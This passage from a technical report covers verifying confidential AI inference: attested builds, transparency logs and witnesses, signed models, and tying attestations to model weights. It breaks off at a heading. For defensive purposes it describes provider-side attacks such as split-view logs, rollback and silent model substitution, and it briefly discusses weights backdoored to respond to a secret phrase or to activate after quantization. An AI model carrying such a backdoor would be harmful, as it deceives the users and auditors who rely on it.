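A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes proving that a particular compiler turned a given source into a given binary, so the user needs neither a TEE nor a rebuild. Imamura thinks current proof systems require too much computation for whole software builds, because the work of proving grows with the complexity of the computation being proved.

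### Certifying code that the customer cannot read

With private source, an attested build tells the customer that a program came from files with a certain hash, but not what those files do. Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a second program that audits the same source inside a TEE. It could scan the code for known faults, bombard it with unusual inputs (fuzzing), have an AI model review it, or check a formal proof. The two signed reports commit to

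build: (h_S, h_C, m_B)

audit: (h_S, h_C, h_X, audit settings, verdict).

Here h_S is the hash of the source, h_C is the hash of the build configuration, h_X is the hash of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof, and m_B is the measurement of the resulting program. The customer checks both signatures, confirms that h_S and h_C agree, and checks that the running service attests to m_B. They see the hashes, the audit settings and the verdict, but never the source, the build configuration, the supporting material or the program.

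The certificate shows that a particular audit gave a particular verdict on this source code. No human auditor vouches for the verdict, so outsiders must be able to inspect both the auditing program and the builder. The strength of the verdict depends on the type of audit. A proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, while a fuzzing report shows only that no failure appeared during that run.

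Developers can also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that customers specify in advance which audits they require. But the auditing program is public, so a developer could still test versions of a backdoor against it until one passed.

Imamura has built only part of this system. The prototype runs Bandit, a Python security scanner, on a script inside Intel's SGX and produces a signed result. It does not include the attested build or the customer's checks.

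### Comparing the three kinds of build

| | Reproducible build | Attested build | Signed build |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | This source and these tools give exactly this program | A measured builder took in this source and its build produced this program | A build service's signing identity vouched for this program and named this source |
| Whom the user trusts | At least one honest rebuilder, and the build tools | The chip maker, whoever has physical access, the builder image and its tools | The build service, the certificate issuer and all code that runs in the build |
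| Who must see the source | Every rebuilder | Only the software inside the TEE | The build service |
| What it costs | Work to remove variation and keep it out, plus a rebuild of every release | TEE hardware, a short start-up delay and 14% more build time in the prototype | Little beyond configuring the hosted service |

Providers can combine these methods. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several chip makers and comparing the outputs. An attacker would have to compromise all of the TEEs to pass off a false result, and users would not have to choose which maker to trust. This could also give private code a check close to independent rebuilding, if the build repeats.

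## How does a transparency log expose a provider that shows different software to different users?

Outsiders can rebuild or review only the versions of a program that they know about. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe an eavesdropping attack in which the provider publishes clean software but also signs a second version that forwards prompts to a third party. The provider sends only one customer's requests to the second version, and the outsiders who checked the clean version never learn that another exists.

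If the customer's client accepts any measurement that the provider has signed, every check passes. A signature shows who approved a file, but not how many other files they approved or which customers received them.

A provider can get away with showing different software to different users only while the second version stays secret. If clients reject any software that isn't in a public transparency log, the provider must either publish the malicious version's measurement or lose the connection to the customer. Sigsum, a log design for signed checksums, defines the whole system as secure if a monitor (someone who reads the entire log) can discover every signed checksum that a user would accept.

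### Proving that an entry is in the log

A client can't download a long log for every connection, so it needs a short proof that one entry is there. Logs provide this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it with two rules:

hash of an entry d = H(0 ‖ d)

hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

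H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The 0 and 1 are single bytes that stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
         h1234                h5678
         /   \                /   \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
      / \     / \          / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4      h5   h6 h7   h8
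```

The root depends on every entry and their order. The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

Say the measurement of the customer's AI service is entry 6. To prove that the entry is in the log, the service sends the client the checkpoint and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The client then does the following.

1. It hashes the entry: h6 = H(0 ‖ entry 6).
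2. It adds the neighbour: h56 = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6).
3. It moves up a level: h5678 = H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78).
4. It computes the root, H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678), and compares it with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two roots match, entry 6 is in the log. The three hashes are the inclusion proof. To forge a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, they take up 640 bytes. If n isn't a power of two, some entries need fewer hashes. For example, the last entry in a seven-entry log needs only two.

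A reader also has to check that the operator only adds to the log. Suppose the reader saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The old root was H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56). The operator sends a consistency proof made up of h1234, h56 and h78, and the reader uses these hashes to calculate both the old root and the new one. If both match the checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered entry 2 after the first checkpoint, h1234 would have changed, and no single value for it would give both roots. Laurie and colleagues show that the number of hashes in such a proof is at most one more than the rounded-up base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21.

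### Two logs under one name

These proofs compare a log only with its own earlier states, so a dishonest operator can keep two different logs. In this attack, called a split view, the operator shows the targeted customer a log that contains the malicious software version and shows everyone else a log that doesn't. Each reader receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs for the log they see. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods cannot prevent split views, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

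Once the operator has split the log, it can't merge the two versions again, because no consistency proof connects them. It has to keep showing the customer the false log as long as the customer's client stores an old checkpoint from that log. If the client stores nothing between connections, the operator doesn't face this constraint.

The operator can also deceive a monitor by replaying an old but genuine state of the log, which is called rollback. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attacker who adds a malicious entry, gives the victim a valid proof of it, and keeps showing the monitor an earlier checkpoint, so that the log seems to have stopped growing. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because every signed statement was true when the operator made it. The remedy is to timestamp each checkpoint, have independent parties check that the timestamp is recent,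 and have monitors reject checkpoints without a recent one. The monitor's check is easy to forget. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, built a small demonstration log for encryption keys and later had to add about 15 lines of code because the monitor accepted old checkpoints.

A provider or cloud company can also run an old version with a known security hole. Its inclusion proof will still be valid, because a log never deletes anything. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest giving entries an expiry date, or having the log certify regularly that no newer version has replaced an entry. If the log issues this certificate daily, a customer can be at most a day behind.

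### Comparing views

The simplest defence against a split view is for readers to compare checkpoints, which is known as gossip. A customer can send a checkpoint to a monitor that has downloaded every entry. The monitor calculates the root for a log of that size. If it differs from the root in the checkpoint, the checkpoint and the operator's signature on it are evidence that the operator kept two logs.

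A false log can be detected if someone who saw it compares checkpoints with someone who saw the public log, over a channel the operator doesn't control. *Fortress* (2026) explains why that is difficult in a messaging service, where users' only connection to each other often runs through the server they want to check. The server can alter the checkpoints they exchange. Signing the checkpoints would help only if users already had each other's genuine keys, which usually come from the same server. Most customers of an AI service have no contact with each other, so the client's developers would have to build the comparison into the client.

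Gossip also fails to detect when a log operator never adds an entry it promised to add. Web browsers are vulnerable to this because they accept a signed promise instead of an inclusion proof. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that no major browser checks inclusion itself, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. A formal analysis of the browsers' system showed that it relies on an honest log. Adding gossip did not remove that reliance, but having an auditor check the promises against the log could. An AI service can avoid the problem by sending an inclusion proof with its attestation report. The client then doesn't need to contact the log, so the log's operator doesn't learn who is connecting.

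### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks a log's growth and co-signs its current state. It stores only the last checkpoint it signed. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof, and the witness signs if the proof is valid. An honest witness will therefore never sign two conflicting versions of the log. Clients can require several co-signatures before they trust an inclusion proof, as the specification *tlog cosignature* recommends. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would build web certificates from an inclusion proof and co-signatures.

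The protection depends on how many signatures both clients and monitors demand. If there are n witnesses, clients require k signatures and monitors require m, then at least

k + m − n

witnesses must have signed both the client's view and the monitor's. A split view is impossible if this number is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. Valsorda gives the example of clients that accept three signatures out of ten, and says that monitors then need at least eight. The overlap is 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so one dishonest witness in the right place would be enough for an attack. If monitors insisted on all ten signatures, the attacker would need three dishonest witnesses, but a single witness going offline would leave monitors without an acceptable checkpoint.

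Clients in Valsorda's own demonstration require signatures from two of three witnesses: Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's firm Geomys, which also runs the log. If monitors apply the same rule, a client and a monitor may again share only one witness, and that witness can be Geomys. The firm could then show one log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, co-sign both, and maintain a split view without an outsider's help. Requiring monitors to collect all three signatures would prevent this unless another witness colluded.

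Extra witnesses under one operator don't add much either. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes a network of dedicated witness devices, all run by TrustFabric, and counts the whole network as one "reputational unit". Client software also has to count independent sources. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying software signatures. The library's option to require evidence from several logs counted individual entries rather than distinct logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

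A stolen witness key is harder to notice than a stolen log key, because a witness keeps no history of what it signed. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes a prototype that runs a witness in a TEE on Google's cloud and lets only a container with a known hash use the key. Anyone relying on this witness needs less trust in its operator but more in AMD and Google.

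In 2026 there were still few witnesses. In April, Google had witnesses for development and staging but was still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists the witnesses of a small Swiss network operator, which was in the same position in June. The Google witness in Valsorda's default policy is the development one, which Google warns people not to rely on for any reason.

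### Running the log inside a TEE

A log operator can also run the log in a TEE and let customers check its software by attestation. Correct log software never signs two conflicting histories, so a single such log needs no gossip or witnesses. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built such a log on Microsoft's CCF. It registered 1,550 entries a second, far more than any AI provider would need for software releases.

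Keeping track of a log's latest state is difficult because its entries have to be stored on disk, outside the TEE's protection, where the operator can replace them with an older copy. *Rollbaccine* (2025) notes that developers often move unmodified programs into CVMs believing that this guarantees integrity, while developers of production systems have had to write their own defences against rollback.

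*Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024) describes how an operator could obtain a signed promise to include a malicious entry and then remove that entry, even if only attested log software can use the signing key. The operator blocks outsiders from reading the log, submits the entry and collects the promise. It then restores the old database and lets readers back in. This removes the entry even though the log has run the right software throughout.

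CCF and a similar system called Nimble prevent this by keeping the latest state in the protected memory of several machines, which must agree on each change. Customers then have to trust the chip maker and the log's code, and trust that the operator cannot copy or roll back the protected memory. Shiina and colleagues point out that if too many machines crash at once, the log may lose both its key and its latest state.

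If a provider runs its AI service and its log on the same make of chip, someone who can forge that chip's attestation reports can impersonate both the service and the log that should expose the impersonation. Witnesses on ordinary computers would not be vulnerable to this attack, so combining witnesses with a TEE gives more protection than using more of either alone.

### When the client should refuse

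With these tools, a client can refuse to send data unless the attested measurement has a valid inclusion proof in a log it recognises. This is stricter than accepting whatever the provider has signed.

1. The client checks the attestation report, as it would without a log.
2. It takes the measurement from the report and constructs the log entry that should exist for it.
3. It verifies the inclusion proof for that entry against a checkpoint.
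4. It checks the log's signature on the checkpoint, the required witness signatures and the timestamp.
5. It sends the prompt only if all of these checks succeed.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Project Oak, a research project on confidential services, both use a rule of this kind. In Oak, the client checks a signed endorsement of the software and a proof that the endorsement is in a log. It also checks that the endorsement and the attestation report identify the same program.

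The client must construct the entry itself, because a valid proof for the wrong entry doesn't show that the software was logged. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes this mistake in Cosign, a widely used tool for signing containers. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, Cosign could accept a software package with a genuine log entry for something else. An attacker with a stolen signing key could therefore sign malicious software without recording it in the log.

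An inclusion proof shows that everyone can see a log entry, but the log may hold many valid versions, and the provider can still reserve one of them for a single customer. Google's claim that Oak's checks guarantee that a client is using the same version as all other clients is therefore too strong. Requiring the newest entry narrows the provider's choice, but it would also interfere with ordinary updates, since large services usually replace their machines a few at a time and run two versions for a while.

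### Making sure that it is the same log

A provider could satisfy the rule dishonestly by starting a second log for one customer. It would register the malicious version there and direct auditors to the first log. The provider would not need to show a split view of either log, since each would have one consistent history.

Attestation doesn't prevent a provider from showing different logs to different users, because a measurement identifies software and not a particular running copy of it. Shiina and colleagues point out that two logs with the same code but different entries both pass attestation. They therefore identify each log by a public key. The log software generates the matching private key inside the TEE and never releases it. Everything the log returns carries a signature traceable to the public key.

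For a log of software releases, the client's developers can build the log's key into the client, and auditors can check that they are reading the log with the same key. Some services also write to a log while they run. CORDE, a system that Shiina and colleagues propose, does this to record each time a user's data leaves the TEE. The attested service must also be tied to one log, or it could write its records to a log that nobody checks. In CORDE, each running copy of the service connects only to a log with a fixed key and measurement, and sends both to the user over the attested connection. The user compares them with the published values before sending anything, and later accepts only records signed with the same key.

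This moves part of the trust to whoever publishes the log's key. A provider that can send one customer a modified client can also give that client a different log key or remove its checks. Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing the key and the measurements in a separate log, but the client needs to know that log's key too. Customers therefore still need a client that the provider can't secretly change for one person, such as an open-source program that they get from somebody else.

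### Reading the entries

An entry in a log can be malicious. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people use "verifying a log" for several different checks and often stop too early. Checking inclusion, consistency and agreement between readers shows that the operator runs the log honestly, but not that the software in the log is safe. Somebody has to examine the entries to determine that, and a monitor should download all of them, because an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match.

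An AI service's log is easy to download because it has few entries. A provider that updates its software every week adds about 52 a year, so an unexplained extra entry would be fairly conspicuous. Judging the entries is much harder than it is for web certificates. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested, so they can recognise a false one immediately. A provider can likewise spot an entry that somebody made with its stolen key. But if the provider itself is the attacker, nobody outside the company has comparable knowledge, and a bare hash in the log gives auditors nothing to review.

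Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore propose that a log reject new versions unless the files behind them are in storage that the provider doesn't control. Auditors could then examine a suspicious version even if the provider had deleted its own copy. Somebody would still have to pay for the audit, and *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) observes that unclear returns may discourage organisations from investing in transparency.

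A provider can also avoid exposure by giving everyone the same software, with a backdoor that activates only for one account. Every customer then sees the same measurement, the log has a single entry for the release, and all the witnesses agree. Only a review of the code could find the backdoor, and the provider could later describe it as a mistake. The log helps investigators by preserving the provider's signed approval of that exact program, but it doesn't alert them to the backdoor.

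Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that this record deters providers because they could be caught at any later date. The argument is strongest for a large company that expects to be in business for years and has a reputation to lose. It is weaker for a small reseller that could close next month, or for a company acting under a secret government order. In either case, the customer has already sent their prompts by the time an auditor finds the entry.

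A customer who can't accept that delay can have the client wait until an auditor has reviewed a version and added a signed statement saying so to the same log. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues allow this but don't make it the default, because waiting also delays urgent patches.

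## What do existing logs of certificates, software, firmware and models record, and who checks them?

Google started the first public log of web certificates in 2013, and developers have since built logs for software packages and firmware. The protection a log gives depends on what its entries record and on whether clients refuse items that aren't in it. Someone also has to read the entries and be able to recognise a false one.

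### Web certificates

A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right website. The certificate links the site's domain name to a public key, and an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs it. Browsers trust several hundred CAs, and any of them can sign a certificate for any domain. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued at least 531 false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2014) notes that DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month, and that nobody may ever learn the full number of false certificates because the company had no complete record of what it had signed.

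Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a logging system. Each entry is a certificate, which names the CA that issued it and the domain it was issued for. The CA normally submits the entry, and the domain's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google had also considered letting sites declare their valid certificates in advance, but a site that lost its key would then have been unreachable until the declaration expired.

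Laurie argued that if clients refuse unlogged certificates, no CA can issue a false one undetected. Browsers introduced this rule in stages to avoid cutting off many websites. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* page, Chrome began in 2015 with a premium class of certificates, added all new ones from the CA Symantec in June 2016, and then covered every certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox did not enforce the rule on desktop computers until February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

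In the best-known case, Google accused Symantec in September 2015 of issuing unauthorised certificates for Google's domains. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) credits the logs with exposing the case, and the investigation that followed found thousands of improper certificates. All the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. The logs also showed that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates. Izenpe, a Spanish CA that ran a log, reused the log's signing key for testing, accidentally produced a split view, and lost its place as a log operator in 2016.

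More recently, Cloudflare missed 12 logged certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its service for looking up domain names. The Croatian CA Fina issued and logged them between February 2024 and August 2025, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company's monitor ignored certificates for numerical addresses, and that the company had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they produced too much noise. Cloudflare runs logs itself and monitors them for its customers, so a less expert company could easily do worse.

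Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It considers the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be logged, and Fina could therefore have skipped the logs. The case qualifies Laurie's argument, since mandatory logging makes a false certificate visible, but this one was in the logs for a year and a half before Cloudflare noticed it.

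### Software packages

Programs in Google's programming language Go import modules, which are packages of source code that other developers publish. Each entry in the Go checksum database gives the hash of one version of a module. The database, which Google operates, adds the entry the first time anyone requests that version, without a submission from the module's author. When a project has no hash of its own for a public module, the go command fetches one from the database "instead of trusting the initial download to be correct", as Go's design proposal puts it. If the downloaded files don't match the hash, the command stops. Anyone with a copy of the database's log can check that no version has two hashes, and authors can check that the hash matches the code they wrote.

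One outside developer has been running the first of these checks since 2020. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes the program, Source Spotter, which now also rebuilds Go's compiler and tools. By October 2025 its builds had matched all 2,672 toolchains published since version 1.21.0, after it stripped Google's signatures from the Mac versions. Wilde and colleagues had far less success with TEE software, but Go's developers had deliberately made every release since 1.21 easy to reproduce.

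Google could still deceive Source Spotter by putting a backdoor in the toolchain and sending the backdoored source only to Source Spotter, while everyone else received clean source. The rebuild would then match the backdoored toolchain. Source Spotter therefore publishes the hash of every source archive it builds, so that others can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

If an author publishes malware, the database also gives everyone that same malware. Valsorda's *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* describes an attacker who published a malicious imitation of a module called BoltDB, then replaced it with harmless code on GitHub. The go command continued to deliver the malicious version, whose hash matched the logged one, while anyone who inspected the GitHub page saw the harmless code.

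Clients can also fail to enforce the check. In May 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-42501* (2026) described a flaw affecting people who download modules through an untrusted intermediary server. According to Go's report, if the server returned an empty answer or one about a different module, the go command would continue as if it had validated the download.

Rekor, the log of the software-signing project Sigstore, records signatures rather than versions. Each entry records that a particular identity signed something, and includes the certificate and signature. For a Python package built on GitHub, the signing process adds an entry that names the repository and workflow. As transparency.dev points out, only the identity's owner can tell whether they authorised the signature. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a tool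 that alerts package maintainers when their identity appears in a new entry. Maintainers must set up the monitor themselves, and a service that would alert subscribers was still only a suggestion.

Such an alert might have helped in the TanStack attack, where malicious packages carried valid provenance from the project's own workflow. The maintainers could have noticed releases they hadn't planned, although only after the packages were public. Clients differ in whether they refuse unlogged packages. Sigstore's verification process checks the log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, but this doesn't protect a user who installs a package without verifying its signature.

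Microsoft has announced a preview of a similar service called Signing Transparency. Its log runs on Microsoft's CCF inside a TEE. Each entry typically contains the hash of a signed file, the original signature, the signer's identity and a countersignature from the service. The developer's signing system submits the entry, and the developer gets a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that customers can check without contacting the log. Customers have to set up their own systems to reject software without a receipt. Outsiders can see each signature in the log. Microsoft says any party can use the log to detect unexpected signing, but usually only the signer knows which signatures to expect.

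### Firmware and phone images

Each entry in the log for the USB armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, records a source commit, a set of build tools and the hash of the resulting firmware. The developers publish the entry, and anyone can repeat the build and check whether the hash matches. The developers also log a signature, so the holder of the release key can spot a release that somebody else made.

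Google's log for its Pixel phones covers complete operating-system images. Each entry gives a build's name and a digest of its contents. Google writes the entries, and owners can read the digest from their own phone and look for it in the log. The phone checks Google's signature when it starts but doesn't check the log, so it would run a signed image that Google had never logged. Outsiders can't rebuild the whole image because parts of it are closed source, so an owner can confirm that Google has published the image on their phone, but not that it came from public source code.

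### Signed models

A model usually consists of several files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing a manifest, which is a list of these files and their hashes. A simplified, invented example looks like this:

```
model:   example-8b
signer:  releases@example.org
files:
  config.json                        sha256  3fa9...c21e
  tokenizer.json                     sha256  b710...5e8d
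  model-00001-of-00002.safetensors   sha256  91de...0734
  model-00002-of-00002.safetensors   sha256  c44b...a8f6
signature over the list:             3045...9b1c
```

A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and checks the signature. The manifest should include small files such as the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), because changing them can change the answers even when the weights stay the same. Publishers can sign with a Sigstore identity or their own key. A signature made with a publisher's own key may not appear in any public log, in which case nobody would notice a second version signed for one customer.

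The signature shows who signed which files, but not how the publisher trained the model or whether a server has loaded it.

Publishers have gone further in adopting model signing than operators have in checking the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format, but that operators still have to set up their servers to check the signatures. The closest thing to automatic enforcement is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The add-on verifies the model before a service starts, but only for services that the operator has labelled. The software company Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products.

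People who run models on their own computers often download a smaller, quantized copy, usually made by somebody else, instead of the signed files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies in GGUF, a common format for local use. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get the same file, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The necessary source material was available for 148 of the collections.

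Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of the collections. They could not reproduce any files in the most common 4-bit format from the published descriptions alone. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, how heavily the publisher had compressed each part, they matched seven of eight files exactly. The compiler setting controls how the computer rounds intermediate results, which can change the stored numbers. One setting gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model's text predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. Exact reproduction therefore seems feasible if publishers record how they made the files.

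A signature would identify the person who made the quantized copy, but they could also sign a backdoored copy. Repeating the quantization would expose this kind of tampering, but not an original model designed by its creator to misbehave only after quantization, because the quantization would have been done correctly.

### Records of how a model was made

Provenance frameworks try to document the steps that produce the final file. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose that each step in preparing data and in training, evaluating and deploying a model should produce a signed record of its inputs and outputs. TEEs would protect the steps, and a transparency service would store the records. A verifier could then detect that a contractor had skipped a stage or swapped a dataset. The prototype covers the fine-tuning (further training) of two small models, including the 2018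 language model BERT, so it gives little evidence about the overhead of recording a large training run across many data centres.

*Atlas* treats model producers as possible attackers but assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers can be trusted. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware. A complete set of records could show which dataset a company used, but someone would still have to inspect the dataset to find poisoned examples.

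Developers can now log such varied claims using a common standard, the architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which the IETF published in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed statement as any information about a product that an identifiable issuer has signed. It could be a list of components, a test result or an audit report. A transparency service checks the issuer's signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The policy must also be in the log, so auditors can check whether the service followed it.

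SCITT lets several issuers make statements about the same product, even conflicting ones, and users decide whom to believe. An outside tester could log an assessment of a provider's new model alongside the provider's own description. But the architecture doesn't cover how participants learn of new statements, so somebody has to organise the monitoring separately. Statements may also be encrypted or contain only a hash, so outsiders may learn little from them. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud's *SCITT Reference APIs* (2026), which defines a common interface to SCITT services, was still a draft in May.

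Independent witnesses for all these logs are also at an early stage. Google and IPng have witnesses, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test system whose operator expects "decent odds of encountering bugs".

### Who can recognise a false entry?

A domain's owner can recognise a false certificate for that domain, but for at least some important problems, most other logs have no reader who can do the same.

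| Problem | Who can recognise it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A CA issued a certificate that the domain's owner didn't request | The owner | Their own records |
| One version of a Go module has two hashes | Anyone | A copy of the log |
| Somebody misused a developer's signing identity | The developer | Their own release history |
| The firmware didn't come from the stated source | Anyone able to build it | The source and the build tools |
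| The source code contains a backdoor | A skilled reviewer, perhaps | The source and a lot of time |
| The model's weights contain a backdoor | Few people, and not reliably | The weights, and tests that happen to trigger it |

An AI provider's log can easily cover the first four kinds of problem, or close equivalents. But users who suspect the provider itself mostly worry about backdoors in the code or the weights. Weights are harder to review than code because they are billions of numbers with no source code to read. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase could also pass every test that doesn't include that phrase.

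## How can an attestation be tied to particular model weights?

A launch measurement usually leaves out the model weights, so an operator could put a different weights file on the disk without changing the measurement. The weights are left out because of their size. For example, the weights of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 554 GB.

A provider could build the weights into the virtual machine image and measure everything together. Tinfoil (2026) chose instead to keep one image and attach different models to it, because its models share most of their supporting software. Providers that keep the weights outside the image can extend the attestation to them in several ways.

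### Recording a hash during loading

The serving software can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the attestation evidence. Intel TDX has registers that accept values after launch, and the software can extend one of them with the hash. Imamura also suggests using the attestation report's free data field or the log Linux can keep of files it opens. The customer has to check the measurement of the serving software first, because other software could load a small model and report the hash of a large one.

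Most of the overhead comes from hashing the whole model file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing it once at startup and reusing the result for every answer. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system built on TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system measures models, evaluations, quantization and chat sessions, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

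With this method an operator can change models without changing the image. But the software will load any file and report its correct hash, so the client has to reject hashes it doesn't expect. If the software hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, the machine's operator can swap the file in between, so the software should hash the copy in protected memory. Tinfoil makes the same objection to checking a model's signature only once, after downloading it.

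### A disk that returns only the right data

The Linux feature dm-verity, which checks a disk against a single hash, works for model weights as well as container images. Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap uses it for weights.

1. Modelwrap downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
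3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4-kilobyte blocks.
4. The operator puts the root hash in the measured command line. If the inference engine later reads a block that doesn't match, it gets an error instead of the data.

The attestation commits the machine to particular weights before it reads any of them. For a public model, anyone can run Modelwrap on it and compare the resulting root hash with the attested one.

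The tree stores one 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block, which takes 1/128 of the image's size. Its upper levels bring the total to about 0.8%, which matches Tinfoil's measurements. Packing Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. The checks make loading a model from a fast disk for the first time take about 80% longer, but they add no overhead once the weights are in GPU memory. Each model has its own root hash and therefore its own launch measurement, so changing models requires a restart and a new reference value.

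dm-verity protects only the disk to which the operator applies it. The serving software could still load a second model from somewhere else, or reduce the precision of the weights after reading them. The measured configuration therefore also has to fix where the engine finds its weights and how it converts them.

### Releasing a key only to measured code

A model's owner may want to run it on someone else's computers without letting the operator copy the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how the owner can encrypt the weights and withhold the key until a server proves what it is running. The server's TEE sends an attestation report, the owner checks it and releases the key, and the TEE decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The owner can automate the check with a key service, and NEAR AI suggests that this service could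 rely on a token from Intel's attestation service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a company may want to keep the weights of models with dangerous capabilities inaccessible even to itself.

The key service has to be available whenever a server starts, and its list of approved measurements needs updating with each software release. Customers also learn less from key release than the owner does. It stops unapproved software from reading these weights, but approved software could still load different ones, and the owner could use the key to encrypt a cheaper model. Tinfoil therefore proposes combining the two methods for private models, so that encryption hides the weights from Tinfoil while dm-verity's root hash still identifies them.

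### Signing each answer

To connect the weights with a particular answer, the serving software can create a signing key when it starts and include the public half in the attestation report. It then signs a statement such as

Sign(h_W, h(system prompt), h(prompt), h(answer), nonce),

where the system prompt is the provider's standing instructions to the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* proposes a similar statement.

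An attested connection shows the customer which machine sent the answer, but the customer can't prove this to anyone else later. A signed statement can serve as evidence in a dispute. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fresh hardware attestation for every answer, which users could show to a regulator. This takes more work than an ordinary signature. With either method, the hardware attests to the software, but the claim about which model produced the answer comes from the software. If a bug sent some requests to another model before signing, the software would produce false statements with valid signatures.

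### DeepSeek requested, Qwen attested

On 5 May 2026, a client program called hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI's attested service but received a response from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests such services daily, reports that the client detected the mismatch because it required the attested model name to match the requested one.

The usual attestation checks can all succeed in a case like this, because a machine running Qwen can have a genuine Intel signature, a fresh nonce, the right encryption key and a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The registry's table has columns for each of these but none for the model's name. According to the registry, NEAR AI's gateway, which forwards requests to the model servers, verified each server's attestation. But it had no list of permitted configurations, so it accepted any TDX machine with up-to-date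 security.

DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and the Qwen model has 122 billion, so the substitution could have saved money. The mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone switched the models for that reason. The operator might have retired DeepSeek-V3.1 and redirected its name to a replacement, or made a routing mistake. The service seems to use aliases for models, since they appear in its error messages. The registry labels the substitution silent but doesn't give a cause or the number of requests affected.

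The check worked because the attested configuration named the Qwen model correctly. If the operator had labelled the Qwen weights "DeepSeek-V3.1", the client would have accepted them. Comparing hashes of the weights would prevent this, as long as the customer knows the correct hash for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Converted weights

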